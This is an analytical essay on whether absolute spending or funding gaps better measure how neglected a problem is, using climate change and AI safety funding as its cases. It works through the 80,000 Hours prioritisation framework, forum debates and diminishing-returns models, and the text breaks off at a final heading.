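# Funding Gaps and Absolute Spending as Measures of Neglect: Climate Change and AI Safety

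## Absolute spending and funding gaps as measures of neglect

People who want to do good with limited money or time often compare global problems, such as malaria, climate change or nuclear war, partly by how neglected they are. They usually measure neglect by adding up what the world now spends on a problem, and treat a small total as a sign that a newcomer's contribution will achieve a lot. Another measure is the funding gap, which is the difference between what solving the problem would cost and what is now spent on it.

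Whether climate change counts as neglected depends heavily on the measure. By absolute spending, it is one of the best-supported causes in the world. Governments, companies and households put more than $2 trillion into it in 2024, according to the Climate Policy Initiative (2026), a research group that tracks such investment. That is far more than is spent on AI safety, the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. But the group's *Global climate finance hits 1.9 trillion* (2025) gives $6 trillion a year as the lowest estimate of what is needed, so current spending covers only about a third of the need.

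### Why anyone measures neglect

A donor with $1,000 to give, or a graduate with a year to spare, wants to know the marginal value of a contribution, which is the good that the next dollar or year of work would do. Neglect is a stand-in for marginal value. If the good achieved is plotted against a problem's total funding, marginal value is the slope of the curve at the current level of funding.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (2017), which deals with charities, starts from the premise that the true curve of returns to funding is usually impossible to observe directly, and often too complicated to use even if someone could observe it. When people talk about diminishing returns or a funding gap, they are describing a model of that curve.

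In some fields, researchers can approximate the slope by studying past programmes. Health economists, for instance, calculate how many years of healthy life a charity adds per dollar spent on different treatments. This method fails for political advocacy, where circumstances keep changing, and for original research, where no one knows how long a discovery will take. It also fails in any field where no one has yet found an intervention or studied one well. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, wrote *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* for these cases. The framework replaces the slope with three quantities that people can at least try to estimate.

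### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

The framework began at the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, and 80,000 Hours developed it further with researchers at Oxford. It asks:

- **Scale:** if we solved this problem, how much better would the world be?
- **Solvability:** if direct effort on the problem doubled, what fraction of what remains would we expect to solve?
- **Neglectedness:** how many people or dollars already go to the problem?

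Stated loosely, these are headings for a discussion. Stated as ratios, they multiply. The essay *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the units (it uses "importance" for scale and "tractability" for solvability):

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

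The percentages cancel, and what remains is marginal value.

Suppose a disease destroys one million years of healthy life each year, $100 million a year goes to fighting it, and doubling that spending would remove 10% of the disease. Scale is then 10,000 healthy years for each 1% of the disease. Solvability is 0.1% of the disease for each 1% of extra money, if the gain is spread evenly over the doubling. One dollar raises a $100 million budget by 0.000001%. Multiplying the three gives a thousandth of a healthy year for the next dollar, or $1,000 per healthy year. If the budget were $10 billion and nothing else changed, a dollar would be a hundred times smaller as a percentage of the budget, and a healthy year would cost $100,000.

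Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016), an Oxford researcher who helped to shape the framework, concedes that adding middle terms that cancel is mathematically trivial, but defends it because the separate terms are easier to interpret and measure than the whole. That seems right for scale and spending, but less so for solvability. 80,000 Hours scored solvability by qualitative judgement until 2017, when it switched to a definition based on a doubling of resources. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, which announced the switch, says that assigning the scores "remains difficult".

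The framework measures neglectedness by the resources a problem receives and has no separate term for the resources it needs. If a problem is so large that doubling the effort would barely reduce it, the scorer has to record that under solvability.

### The scoring scale for spending

Spending on different problems varies so widely that 80,000 Hours uses a logarithmic scale, in which a difference of two points represents a factor of ten. This also lets users add the three scores instead of multiplying the factors. The scale for neglectedness is as follows.

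| Score | Direct annual spending | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | $100,000 or less | 1 or fewer |
| 10 | $1 million | 10 |
| 8 | $10 million | 100 |
| 6 | $100 million | 1,000 |
| 4 | $1 billion | 10,000 |
| 2 | $10 billion | 100,000 |
| 0 | $100 billion | 1 million |

When funding and staffing give different scores, 80,000 Hours uses the lower one, because that is where most of the resources are. It illustrates this with a problem that receives $10 billion, which it scores 4, but its table gives 2, and only the table fits the rule of two points per factor of ten. Scores above 10 are rare by design because, without a thorough search, 80,000 Hours assumes that even an obscure problem receives at least $1 million.

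80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is a better choice than another when their summed scores differ by four points or more, and considers a difference of three or less a close call. Spending alone can create a difference of twelve points, while solvability, scored from 0 to 8, can create a difference of eight. A large difference in budgets will therefore often decide a comparison unless scale or solvability strongly favors the better-funded problem. However, the scores sometimes imply that one problem is 10,000 times more effective to work on than another, and 80,000 Hours says it doesn't believe the real differences are that large.

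The scale counts only direct effort, meaning resources that people devote to solving a problem. Ageing is the standard example. People spend very little on preventing ageing as such, yet most of the progress probably comes from biomedical research with other purposes. 80,000 Hours does not count that research as direct effort, but expects it to lower the solvability score because others will already have tried many of the promising approaches.

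Climate finance does not fit this rule well, because the total includes private investment, and a company may build a solar farm simply because it is profitable. Counting only money spent for the climate's sake would give a figure below $2 trillion. Still, the total would have to fall by 95% to reach $100 billion, the point at which the scale reaches zero.

### The best opportunities go first

According to 80,000 Hours, a large budget counts against a problem because people take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar goes to something a little less good. Mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, which leaves less for a new donor to do. The same thing happens inside a single charity. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the example of Malaria Consortium, which sends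 treatments first to the regions with the most malaria and the least medicine. As it raises more money, it moves on to regions where malaria is less common, and the same sum saves fewer lives.

80,000 Hours cites an estimate that in the 2000s, a donor who paid for wider childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa could have saved a life for roughly $300 in today's money. The cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life saved. The rise is in the direction the argument predicts, but its tenfold size is only illustrative because the two figures come from different estimators and cover different interventions.

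As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours suggests that if two problems are similar in scale and one receives ten times the resources, progress on it will be roughly ten times harder. The rule assumes a particular shape for the returns curve, and 80,000 Hours allows for exceptions, such as a problem with fewer than a hundred people working on it, where extra effort may bring increasing returns. It also says that low spending is a good sign only if others are staying away for bad reasons, such as caring little about future generations, and not because the problem is close to hopeless. People often omit this condition when they repeat the argument.

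### Need, gap and funded share

In ordinary speech, "neglected" can also mean that something got less than it should have. A child can be neglected in this sense even if a good deal of money was spent on it. Cotton-Barratt says "uncrowdedness" instead, because some people use "neglected" to mean that an area ought to receive more, whereas he means only that few people are working there. He also separates the question of how much the world should spend on a problem in total from the question of how valuable extra spending would be, given what others already spend. A phrase like "high priority" conflates the two. Climate change may look very big on the question about totals. He thinks that question often suits a society deciding what to do collectively, and the question about extra spending suits an individual or a small group.

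People who have the total in mind need a figure for it, and three terms follow from that figure:

- **Estimated need** is the spending that someone calculates is required to reach a stated goal, such as limiting warming to 1.5°C.
- The **funding gap** is estimated need minus current spending.
- The **funded share** is current spending divided by estimated need.

The term "funding gap" has had a narrower meaning in philanthropy. The Centre for Effective Altruism describes a strict version, in which a charity can usefully spend up to a certain amount and nothing beyond it, and the gap is that amount minus what the charity has already received. The Centre doubts that anyone really believes in so sharp a cut-off. In its more plausible version, the gap is how much more the charity can receive before the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. This gap shrinks whenever a better alternative turns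 up, even if the charity has not changed.

A climate funding gap is the difference between the estimated cost of meeting a climate target and current spending. It does not measure whether the next dollar would do more good on climate than somewhere else.

Absolute spending and funding gaps can rank the same problems in opposite orders. In a hypothetical case, sea walls receive $50 billion a year, but adequate protection would cost $200 billion. Monitoring of a rare crop disease receives $50 million a year, and a full programme would cost $62.5 million. The crop disease is more neglected when measured by absolute spending, but sea walls have the larger funding gap.

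| | Sea walls | Crop disease |
|---|---|---|
| Current spending per year | $50 billion | $50 million |
| Estimated need per year | $200 billion | $62.5 million |
| Funding gap per year | $150 billion | $12.5 million |
| Funded share | 25% | 80% |

The crop disease receives a thousandth as much money as the sea walls, so it scores six points higher for neglectedness on the 80,000 Hours scale, which uses absolute spending. But the sea walls are more neglected when measured by the share of needed funding that has been provided, or by the funding gap in dollars.

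Both measures have weaknesses. The funded share depends heavily on who sets the goal and estimates its cost. Suppose plant scientists now decide that a proper monitoring programme would cost $500 million a year. The funded share for the crop disease would fall from 80% to 10%, below that of the sea walls, even though spending on both had stayed the same.

Absolute spending also depends on how broadly the problem is defined. If the sea walls are divided into a hundred equal stretches of coast, each stretch receives $500 million, which adds four points to its neglectedness score, but its funded share is still 25%. In the full framework, the higher score is offset because each stretch also has a hundredth of the problem's scale. Errors arise when someone quotes the spending figure by itself or changes the definition partway through. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a 2025 essay on rough calculations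 with the framework, lists the second as a common mistake, in which people use a broad version of a problem to estimate its importance and a narrow version to estimate how much others invest in it.

### Annual and cumulative need

Some needs require recurring funding, while others require a single total. Malaria bednets last about two years and then need replacing, so the relevant figure is spending in the current period. Researchers have to develop a malaria vaccine only once, so, as 80,000 Hours points out, the relevant figure is everything spent on the search to date.

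In essays for Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt distinguishes problems by how well anyone can estimate their cost. Giving every child a laptop is hard, but it means repeating a known task many times, so a planner can price it fairly well. Building an economical fusion reactor is a one-off problem. He models such a problem as solved once the resources spent on it reach a threshold, but no one knows where that threshold lies. He has in mind cases where no tenfold range, such as $1 billion to $10 billion, has more than about a 30% chance of containing it. Quoting a single figure for the need in such a case hides most of the uncertainty. His examples include writing down a concrete description of human values, which some AI safety researchers have thought necessary.

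Confusing a total need with an annual one can easily produce a meaningless funded share. Suppose a research problem will take $10 billion in total, the world has spent $2 billion on it so far, and spending runs at $500 million a year. The sensible funded share is 20%, and at the present rate the work will finish in sixteen years. Dividing this year's $500 million by the $10 billion gives 5%, which is meaningless because it would halve if the accounts covered six months. For infrastructure that needs $10 billion every year, 5% would be the correct share, and it would stay at 5% until the budget rose.

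Annual budgets can also mislead about how much work has already been done in a field. Cotton-Barratt gives a formula for calculating total spending to date from the current budget and the growth rate, assuming steady growth. By this formula, a field growing at 5% a year has spent about 21 times its current annual budget, while one growing at 50% a year has spent three times its current budget. Two fields with the same budget this year can therefore differ sevenfold in the work already done.

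Problems often combine research with other kinds of work. Addressing climate change mainly involves building and replacing things at costs that engineers can estimate, along with some research. AI safety consists more of questions that researchers would need to answer only once, though testing each new system is a recurring expense.

People who rank problems by absolute spending conclude that climate change, which receives about $2 trillion a year, is far less neglected than AI safety. Climate advocates reply that spending should be compared with what is needed, and that the world falls several trillion dollars a year short of that.

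## The case that climate is underfunded, and the replies

UN officials and ministers make this argument in public when they ask governments for money. At the UN's annual climate conference, COP31, in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told national leaders that finance must be "adequate, affordable and readily available" (UN, *Transcript of remarks made by UN Secretary-General António Guterres*, 2026). He said global emissions have to fall by about 6% a year and that current national plans would achieve at most a third of that.

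Two days later he said that even tripling adaptation finance would cover less than 30% of the need, as Xinhua's *UN chief urges developed countries to step up climate finance* (2026) reports. That implies that less than 10% of the need is funded today. This fits his earlier estimate, in the *Secretary-General's message on the release of the Adaptation Gap Report* before the previous conference, that developing countries need more than twelve times the adaptation finance they receive.

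Murat Kurum, the Turkish minister who presided over COP31, had made the same comparison for the whole world in September. He put needs at $7.5 trillion to $9 trillion a year and funding at about $1.9 trillion, and called the difference a "chasm", Hürriyet Daily News reported. By his figures, 21% to 25% of the need is funded. He also noted that NATO allies have promised to spend 5% of GDP on defence and related security by 2035, and asked for similar ambition on climate.

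Some of the shortfalls quoted in Antalya are measured against a negotiated goal, which may be higher or lower than the estimated need. allAfrica's *COP31* (2026), for example, cites an assessment that finance for developing countries could fall $840 billion a year short of the $1.3 trillion goal that countries negotiated at COP29 in Baku in 2024.

The conference ended on 22 November without agreement on an overarching text. allAfrica's *UN Chief Blames Fossil Fuel Interests for Climate Inaction* reports that a draft circulated three days earlier had already dropped a proposal for at least $120 billion a year for adaptation by 2035. Xinhua's *UN chief voices disappointment at COP31 outcome* (2026) quotes Guterres's response that every delay makes the task "harder and more costly". If he is right, the longer governments wait, the more money will be needed.

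### The argument in full

Put as strongly as its advocates could put it, the argument runs like this:

1. Climate change does severe harm, and every further bit of warming adds to it.
2. Limiting the harm takes a very large programme of investment, most of which engineers already know how to carry out.
3. The world pays for only a fraction of that programme each year, and delay raises the eventual bill.
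4. The unfunded part contains many projects about as good as those already under way.
5. So the next dollar spent on climate still does a great deal of good, however many dollars came before it.

It follows that a ranking which marks climate down for its $2 trillion undervalues work on it.

The speeches in Antalya mostly concern the first three steps. The fourth step connects a funding gap to marginal value, and the size of the gap can't establish it, because the last quarter of a programme may cost far more per tonne of emissions than the first. Guterres did offer some evidence for the fourth step. Emerging and developing economies outside China have nearly two-thirds of the world's people but receive less than a fifth of clean-energy investment, and most of them pay two to three times more to borrow. Good projects probably go unbuilt in those countries because credit is expensive.

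Xinhua also reports him as saying that each additional dollar of public money put into a development bank's capital can mobilise eight to ten dollars of financing. This ratio measures the money raised, but a donor would also need to know what that money achieves.

### Robertson's objection to the 2016 score

The most explicit attack on absolute spending as a measure of neglect is Martin Hare Robertson's *Updated Climate Change Problem Profile* (2019). He posted it under the name mchr3k on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. It disputes the score of 2 out of 12 for neglectedness that 80,000 Hours gave climate change in 2016.

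80,000 Hours put world spending on preventing climate change at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, which would score zero for neglectedness. It then cut the estimate tenfold, reasoning that much of the spending would have happened anyway, did not focus on the extreme risks the profile covered, or went to the wrong things.

Robertson thought a scale based on spending undervalues problems that need a lot of capital, since $10 billion a year may be far too little for some of them. He preferred to compare current funding with the total required. He quoted a UN statement that the world would have to increase its efforts three- to fivefold to hold warming to 1.5°C, and inferred that climate work had probably not yet reached diminishing returns. He also complained that the scale favours causes where one extra person has a large effect, and so misses causes that have many workers but could still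 use many more.

The UN statement shows that plenty of work remains, but not that it would be as productive as the work already done.

Robertson first proposed a neglectedness score of 6, then lowered it to 4 within two weeks. Even a 4 implies spending of about $1 billion a year, but his own profile put climate investment at $463 billion. He also dropped "extreme risks" from the title so that the profile would cover all of climate change. This should have lowered the score, because it removes one of 80,000 Hours' reasons for discounting the total.

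### His estimate of solvability

Robertson also wanted to raise the solvability score from 4 to 6. A score of 4 means that doubling the resources would solve about 1% of the problem, and a score of 6 means about 10%. He took his costs from Project Drawdown, a research effort that assessed 80 ways of cutting emissions. Together they would cost $29.6 trillion and avoid 1,034 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2020 and 2050. If emissions stayed at their 2018 level of 37 billion tonnes a year, they would total 1,110 billion tonnes over those thirty years, so the 80 measures would avoid nearly all of them.

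Investment at the time was $463 billion a year, or $13.9 trillion over thirty years. Doubling it would give $27.8 trillion, almost enough to pay for everything on the list. Robertson concluded that a doubling would solve between 10% and 100% of the problem, and used 10% to be cautious.

He warned that the calculation had many flaws. One is that it treats existing investment inconsistently. If the first $13.9 trillion is already paying for half of Drawdown's list, emissions should fall even if investment doesn't double, and 37 billion tonnes a year is the wrong baseline. If it is paying for other things, doubling it adds only enough money for $13.9 trillion's worth of the list. Either way, the extra money buys about half the list, which is still well above the 10% he settled on.

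The record since 2015–16 is a rougher check on the estimate. Climate investment more than quadrupled between then and 2024, to over $2 trillion, yet emissions reached a record in 2025, according to Guterres. This doesn't refute the estimate, because emissions might have risen further without the money, and solar panels installed in 2024 will go on displacing coal for decades. Guterres also said that solar power alone met nearly three-quarters of the growth in world electricity demand in 2025. But the record suggests that dividing a budget by a total cost is an unreliable way to predict what doubling the budget will achieve.

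### Kit's reply about cost

A commenter called Kit thought the Drawdown figures were the part of the post most worth pursuing, because a detailed analysis of them could become a proper cost-effectiveness estimate. Kit objected to the neglectedness score, arguing that giving a problem a higher score because it is expensive leaves cost out of the assessment of cost-effectiveness.

Robertson answered with an example in which two problems each have $50 today, but one would take $100 to solve completely and the other $200. He said they are not equally neglected, because the $200 problem is much further from being solved. In this report's terms, their funded shares are 50% and 25%. Kit accepted that someone could use "neglected" that way, but only if they also redefined scale or solvability, because otherwise the framework's units no longer cancel to give good done per dollar.

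Kit is right about this. The difference between the two problems belongs under solvability, where it counts against the $200 problem. If progress is proportional to money, another $50 solves the cheaper problem but leaves the $200 problem half unsolved. Robertson also said he didn't believe climate change was at saturation point, which is a claim about solvability too.

Robertson's revised scores raised climate's total from 20 to 24. Two of the four extra points are for solvability and depend on whether the Drawdown estimate holds up. The other two are for neglectedness, and they overstate tenfold the percentage by which a dollar enlarges the climate budget. Without those two points, climate would score 22, and its gap behind AI risk, which 80,000 Hours scored at 26 in May 2020, would widen from two points to four.

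### The choice of target

Another commenter, StevenKaas, objected that Robertson's estimate of need was based on staying under a mostly arbitrary temperature with a mostly arbitrary probability. He thought it more useful to know how much future temperatures would change if emissions fell. Kit made the related point that "we need to do Y" assumes the conclusion, whereas "if we want to achieve X, we need to do Y" shows which actions have which effects.

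Advocates can answer that there are reasons for the 1.5°C limit. Robertson cited a 2018 special report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. The report found that about 420 million fewer people would be frequently exposed to extreme heatwaves if warming were held to 1.5°C instead of 2°C. That is a strong reason to want less warming, but it doesn't justify 1.5°C in particular, since 1.6°C would presumably also be much better than 2°C. A tipping point at a known temperature would better justify a fixed limit. Robertson worried about tipping points but acknowledged that scientists understand them poorly.

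The estimated need also depends on the chosen probability of staying under 1.5°C. His figure for the remaining carbon budget, 420 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, gave a 66% chance. A higher chance would require a smaller budget and faster cuts, which would probably raise the estimated need even if neither the climate nor anyone's spending had changed.

By November 2026 Guterres was telling leaders that the world will inevitably overshoot 1.5°C, but that how far and for how long is still to be decided. A funding gap calculated for a goal the world will miss no longer describes what the money would buy. StevenKaas's question still makes sense whether or not the target is met. Advocates should welcome that, because it means that avoiding a tonne of emissions still reduces harm after the limit is passed.

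### Judging neglect by results

Robertson returned to the subject on the forum in May 2020. He now complained that effective altruists call climate change "not neglected" because of the effort people put into it, and argued that they should look at the results instead. In the comments he said that climate change would stop being neglected once humanity started to flatten the emissions curve.

One commenter replied that by this standard a severe problem that nobody can solve would deserve all our effort forever, and we would achieve nothing. Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same evidence, arguing that if so many people have worked on emissions and emissions are still rising, there are probably no easy gains left.

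The first reply seems logically decisive to me, but the second goes too far. Economic growth also raises emissions, so the total can rise even when individual projects work well. We can't tell from the total how much the next project would do, which both sides need to know.

A commenter on Robertson's earlier post had given a better reason to expect low returns. In the causes that effective altruists favour, most of the work is still basic research and early policy advocacy, which can steer governments and markets that would otherwise have done nothing for years. A newcomer to climate work is less likely to have such an outsized effect because so many people already work on it. The commenter still thought there was a good case for climate work because of how much harm more of it could prevent.

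### The army analogy

In the 2020 post, Robertson compared the framework's advice to refusing to join an army in wartime because it already has lots of soldiers. He allowed that this reasoning might make sense for an individual, but he thought it was obviously wrong for a population, because the war must be won.

A government raising an army has to ask how many soldiers the war requires, and having many already in uniform is no reason to stop recruiting. A volunteer has a different decision, whether to become the millionth soldier or take a job in a munitions factory that can't find workers. She may do more good in the factory even if the army is too small for the war. The analogy is a good answer to people who think society has done enough about climate change, but it doesn't settle what the volunteer should do, as Robertson's own concession suggests.

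If everyone reasoned as she does, there would still be an army. Each further recruit matters more when fewer people enlist, so eventually the same reasoning favors volunteering for the front. It goes wrong if people act on old numbers, or if recruits take so long to train that people notice the shortage too late.

Donors are mostly in the volunteer's position, even when they act together. One commenter guessed that the whole effective altruism movement might direct a few hundred million dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for climate. Finance ministers, and to some extent voters, are in the government's position.

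Another commenter objected to the war analogy because a war typically presents one problem that everyone must help solve, whereas the world now faces dozens, many with far fewer people working on them than climate change. The commenter added that treating work on the others as desertion makes it harder to compare them. Robertson replied that he strongly favoured impartial comparison and had not claimed that climate was the most important cause.

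### Almost every cause falls short of its ideal

Another writer on the forum objects to appeals of this kind from any cause, because nearly every charity can truthfully say that its field receives less than it should. Nobody should die for lack of a $3 bednet, for example. Hearing this from every charity doesn't help a donor choose between them. The writer adds that charitable giving has stayed at around 2% of income for decades, so a dollar raised by one charity would normally have gone to another.

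That last point applies less to climate finance, most of which doesn't come from charity. Kurum asked governments and investors for money, and Guterres wanted to tax the profits of oil companies, the nine largest of which made $95 billion in one quarter. Money from those sources wouldn't necessarily reduce donations to AI safety.

The same writer also criticizes comparisons of absolute spending, since almost any cause looks poorly funded beside something else, such as the $15 billion a year spent on ice cream in the United States. The writer advises comparing the narrow options a donor is really considering, for instance food systems against clean energy within climate. This is as much an argument against quoting the $2 trillion as against quoting Kurum's chasm, because a donor considering work on climate and food wants to know who else funds that work.

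A commenter there suggested judging causes by the resources they receive relative to what a solution needs, which is Robertson's measure. The commenter observed that climate has received far more than AI safety, but that it is unclear whether its funded share is higher. Advocates of climate spending could take this as support, since AI safety might have more of its need funded. On Kurum's figures, though, that would be true only if AI safety needs less than about four or five times what it now receives. Until someone estimates that need, the funded share can't show which cause is more neglected.

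### Three claims that people run together

Guterres and Kurum claim that society should spend more on climate change. That is true only if the extra spending does more good than whatever governments, companies and households would otherwise do with the money. Very little of that money would otherwise go to AI safety. A funding gap is useful evidence for the claim if the goal behind it is worth its cost. Someone who ranks AI safety first can agree with all of this and also think that society should spend more on AI safety.

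Robertson's claim that climate has not reached sharply diminishing returns needs evidence that the next projects in line achieve nearly as much per dollar as those just completed. He pointed out that many of Drawdown's solutions should be profitable. But investors will often fund profitable projects without help, so a donor adds most where something stops investors, such as the high cost of borrowing in poorer countries.

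To argue that a given donor should choose climate over AI safety, one has to estimate what additional money would achieve at the best available project in each field. Showing that returns in climate have barely diminished is not enough, because they could still be lower than the returns in AI safety. Climate's low neglectedness does not settle the comparison either. One forum commenter agreed that climate is not neglected but saw a fairly clear path to making a difference there, and had almost no idea how to make progress on AI safety.

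Robertson did not go this far. In 2020 a commenter asked him whether he agreed that, as his score of 24 implied, extra work on climate was worth less than extra work on AI risk and slightly more than work on biosecurity. He said that sounded about right.

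## What diminishing returns imply for each measure

In the example that Robertson and Kit disputed, two problems each have $50, but one needs $100 and the other $200. How fast returns diminish determines whether the larger need makes the next dollar more or less valuable.

A returns function gives the good done at every level of funding, so it shows how the value of an extra dollar changes as funding grows. A funding gap is a single number and can't show this. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Room for more funding* reports an argument that returns functions are generally clearer and more accurate than funding gaps.

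### The value of the next dollar

Let V be the value of solving the whole problem, x the amount the world now spends on it, and N the estimated need. The funded share is then x/N. Let f(x/N) be the fraction of the problem solved at that share, so that f is 0 with no spending and 1 when spending meets the need.

The good done so far is V × f(x/N). One more dollar raises the funded share by 1/N, and the slope of f at the present funded share, written f′, says how much of the problem that rise solves. So:

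value of the next dollar = V × f′(x/N) ÷ N

Need appears twice in this formula. As Robertson argues, a larger need means a lower funded share, and if returns diminish, the slope f′ is steeper at that lower share because many of the best projects still lack money. But as Kit argues, a larger need also means dividing by a larger N, because each dollar then pays for a smaller part of the programme.

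Multiplying and dividing by x turns the formula into the three factors that 80,000 Hours uses:

V × [(x/N) × f′(x/N)] × 1/x

V is scale, and 1/x is neglectedness measured by absolute spending. The term in brackets is solvability, the fraction of the problem solved for a given percentage rise in spending. Solvability already includes N, so someone who has estimated it properly should not count need again under neglectedness. 80,000 Hours uses the fraction of the remaining problem, while this formula uses the fraction of the whole problem, but the result is the same if scale also refers to what remains.

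Robertson's measure of neglectedness replaces 1/x with N/x. The extra N cancels the N we were dividing by, which leaves V × f′(x/N), the value of raising the funded share by a given amount, regardless of cost. Raising that share by one percentage point costs $1 for the $100 problem and, on Kurum's figures, $75 billion to $90 billion a year for climate. The measure leaves out this difference in cost.

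Splitting the formula into three factors causes trouble when nobody has spent anything on a problem. Cooper (2017) objects in *Against neglectedness*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, that any work on such a problem is an infinite percentage increase, so its solvability is undefined. The unsplit formula still works if the slope at zero is finite, and gives V × f′(0) ÷ N.

### The $100 and $200 problems

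Suppose the two problems are equally valuable to solve. Let f(s) be the share of a problem solved when a share s of the needed money has been provided. Two possible curves give opposite rankings. If f(s) = √s, a quarter of the money solves half the problem. If f(s) = 1 − (1 − s)⁴, a quarter of the money solves 68% of it, and the last dollars achieve much less than on the first curve.

| | $100 problem | $200 problem |
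|---|---|---|
| Current spending | $50 | $50 |
| Funded share | 50% | 25% |
| Funding gap | $50 | $150 |
| Solved so far if f(s) = √s | 71% | 50% |
| **Solved by the next dollar if f(s) = √s** | **0.71%** | **0.50%** |
| Solved so far if f(s) = 1 − (1 − s)⁴ | 94% | 68% |
| **Solved by the next dollar if f(s) = 1 − (1 − s)⁴** | **0.50%** | **0.84%** |

Absolute spending ranks the problems equally, which is wrong on both curves unless solvability makes up the difference. The funding gap ranks the $200 problem first, which is correct only on the second curve. Replacing 1/x with N/x would also rank the $200 problem first on the first curve, even though a dollar spent on it does 29% less good than a dollar spent on the other problem.

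If returns don't diminish, need matters only as the cost of solving the problem. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* gives the example of a pile of trash in a backyard, where the cost of hauling it away is roughly proportional to the amount removed. The next dollar is then worth V ÷ N, which is 1% of the value of solving the $100 problem and 0.5% of the value of solving the $200 problem, regardless of past spending.

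For any curve, a larger need raises the value of the next dollar only where a 1% rise in the funded share would reduce the curve's slope by more than 1%. On the square-root curve, the reduction is always 0.5%, so a larger need always lowers the value of the next dollar. On the second curve, the reduction exceeds 1% only when the funded share is above 25%.

The $200 problem is exactly at that point. A $400 problem with the same $50 would gain 0.67% from the next dollar, and a $1,000 problem only 0.34%. The slope of this curve never exceeds 4, however small the funded share, while the cost can rise without limit. By Kurum's figures, climate is 21% to 25% funded. If climate followed this curve, which nobody has shown, a larger estimate of its need would lower the value of the next dollar.

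Cooper argues that returns diminish more slowly on bigger problems, because a bigger problem contains more sub-problems at every level of difficulty. Building a robust system of global governance, for example, involves far more work than eliminating the parasitic disease schistosomiasis. The formula gives the same result, since a larger N stretches the curve to the right. But this also makes the curve shallower at the start, and slowly diminishing returns are no advantage if they start low.

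### When the more expensive problem is worth more

So far the two problems have been equally valuable to solve, which favors the cheaper one. But problems that cost more to solve are often larger. If solving the $200 problem does twice as much good as solving the $100 problem, then on the square-root curve its next dollar is worth 1.00, against 0.71 for the $100 problem, and the ranking reverses. Any ratio above 1.41 would reverse it.

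If worth always rose in proportion to need, V ÷ N would be the same for every problem. If the problems also had the same curve of diminishing returns, the next dollar would do the most good wherever the funded share was lowest, and Robertson's measure would rank problems correctly. These conditions might roughly hold for similar programmes in different places, such as vaccination in two provinces, but they are much less plausible for climate change and AI safety.

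In the earlier example, the sea walls need 3,200 times as much money as the crop-disease programme, and they are 25% funded while the programme is 80% funded. On the square-root curve, the next dollar does more good on the sea walls only if adequate sea walls are worth more than about 1,800 times as much as the full crop-disease programme. A donor cannot work out whether they are from the funded share or the gap.

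### Thresholds

Some projects achieve nothing until most of the money has arrived. The forum essay *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) gives the examples of a railway, a cruise liner and a documentary film. If work is certain to stop before completion, the next 1% of progress is worthless. Cooper calls these "clustered value problems" and also includes vaccines, cold fusion, eliminating an infectious disease, and designing a safe AI if any small error could be disastrous.

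For such a problem the curve is flat until the threshold, so the formula gives the next dollar a value of zero almost everywhere. Cooper argues instead that every unit of work is equally valuable, because someone has to work through the hard parts as well as the easy ones, so diminishing returns hardly matter. This fairly shares the credit for a project that gets finished, but it doesn't help a donor decide whether to contribute to one that may not be.

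A donor who can close the whole funding gap alone should ignore the money already spent and divide the project's value by the gap. If both of the problems above were all-or-nothing, the donor would achieve more per dollar by closing the smaller gap. Closing the $50 gap would solve 2% of the $100 problem per dollar, while closing the $150 gap would solve 0.67% of the $200 problem per dollar.

Now suppose the donor has only $20 to put towards the $150 gap. The donation decides whether the project succeeds only if other people contribute at least $130 but less than $150. If they contribute less, the project fails anyway, and if they contribute $150 or more, it would have succeeded without the donor. So a wide gap is a reason not to give when a donor can't close it and has no reason to think others will almost close it. It is a weaker reason for a government that can commit the whole sum, or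 for a donor whose pledge persuades others to join.

*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, a forum draft from October 2025, defends the formal framework by pointing out that its three factors multiply to the slope of the returns curve whatever the curve's shape, even if it is flat until set-up costs are paid. That is correct, but on such a curve the slope at the current budget is the wrong thing to look at. The draft itself compares judging by the next dollar alone to a greedy algorithm, which always takes the best immediate step and can miss a better route.

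Most emissions cuts don't have a threshold of this kind, because each tonne avoided reduces warming a little. Individual projects often do have one. A flood barrier, for example, protects nobody until it is finished. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* notes that partial solutions may have some value even for problems that people often describe as all-or-nothing, such as AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

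### Returns that rise before they fall

Returns can also rise gradually. The forum post *A formalization of negelectness and it's implications* suggests that as a field grows, its workers can specialise and universities start to train people for it. Cooper adds that researchers may have to do a lot of groundwork before anyone can tell which projects are best. Established organisations can also take risks that new ones can't, because new ones have to prove themselves.

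One commenter on the tractability essay assessed adaptation to extreme heat as a possible area for donations and found no organisation working on it. A list of what heat adaptation needs would have shown almost none of it funded, but a donor had nowhere to send money. Paying someone to start an organisation might have been worthwhile, depending on what happened afterwards.

Spending can also reduce the need itself. When production of a good doubles, its cost tends to fall by a fixed percentage, a pattern that Cotton-Barratt attributes to learning by doing. A government that buys solar panels early makes later panels cheaper for everyone, so N falls as x rises. The formula above holds N fixed, so it understates the value of such spending. This effect gives climate advocates a better argument than the size of the gap does, although it applies most strongly to technologies that are still expensive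 and produced in small numbers.

A field's total budget can also hide whether it is short of money or labour. *A formalization of negelectness* gives an invented example in which output depends on the square root of the product of money and labour. Malaria nets have 100 units of money and 10 of labour, while carbon cuts have 30 of each. Another unit of labour adds 158 units of output to malaria nets and 50 to carbon cuts, even though malaria nets have nearly twice the total resources. Another unit of money adds about 16 to malaria nets and 50 to carbon cuts. In this example, a donor should therefore choose carbon cuts and a job-seeker should choose malaria nets.

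80,000 Hours isn't sure that returns increase even in very small problem areas, because the first people to work on a problem learn whether it is worth pursuing. It expects increasing returns to be more common inside organisations than across whole problem areas.

### When nobody knows the need

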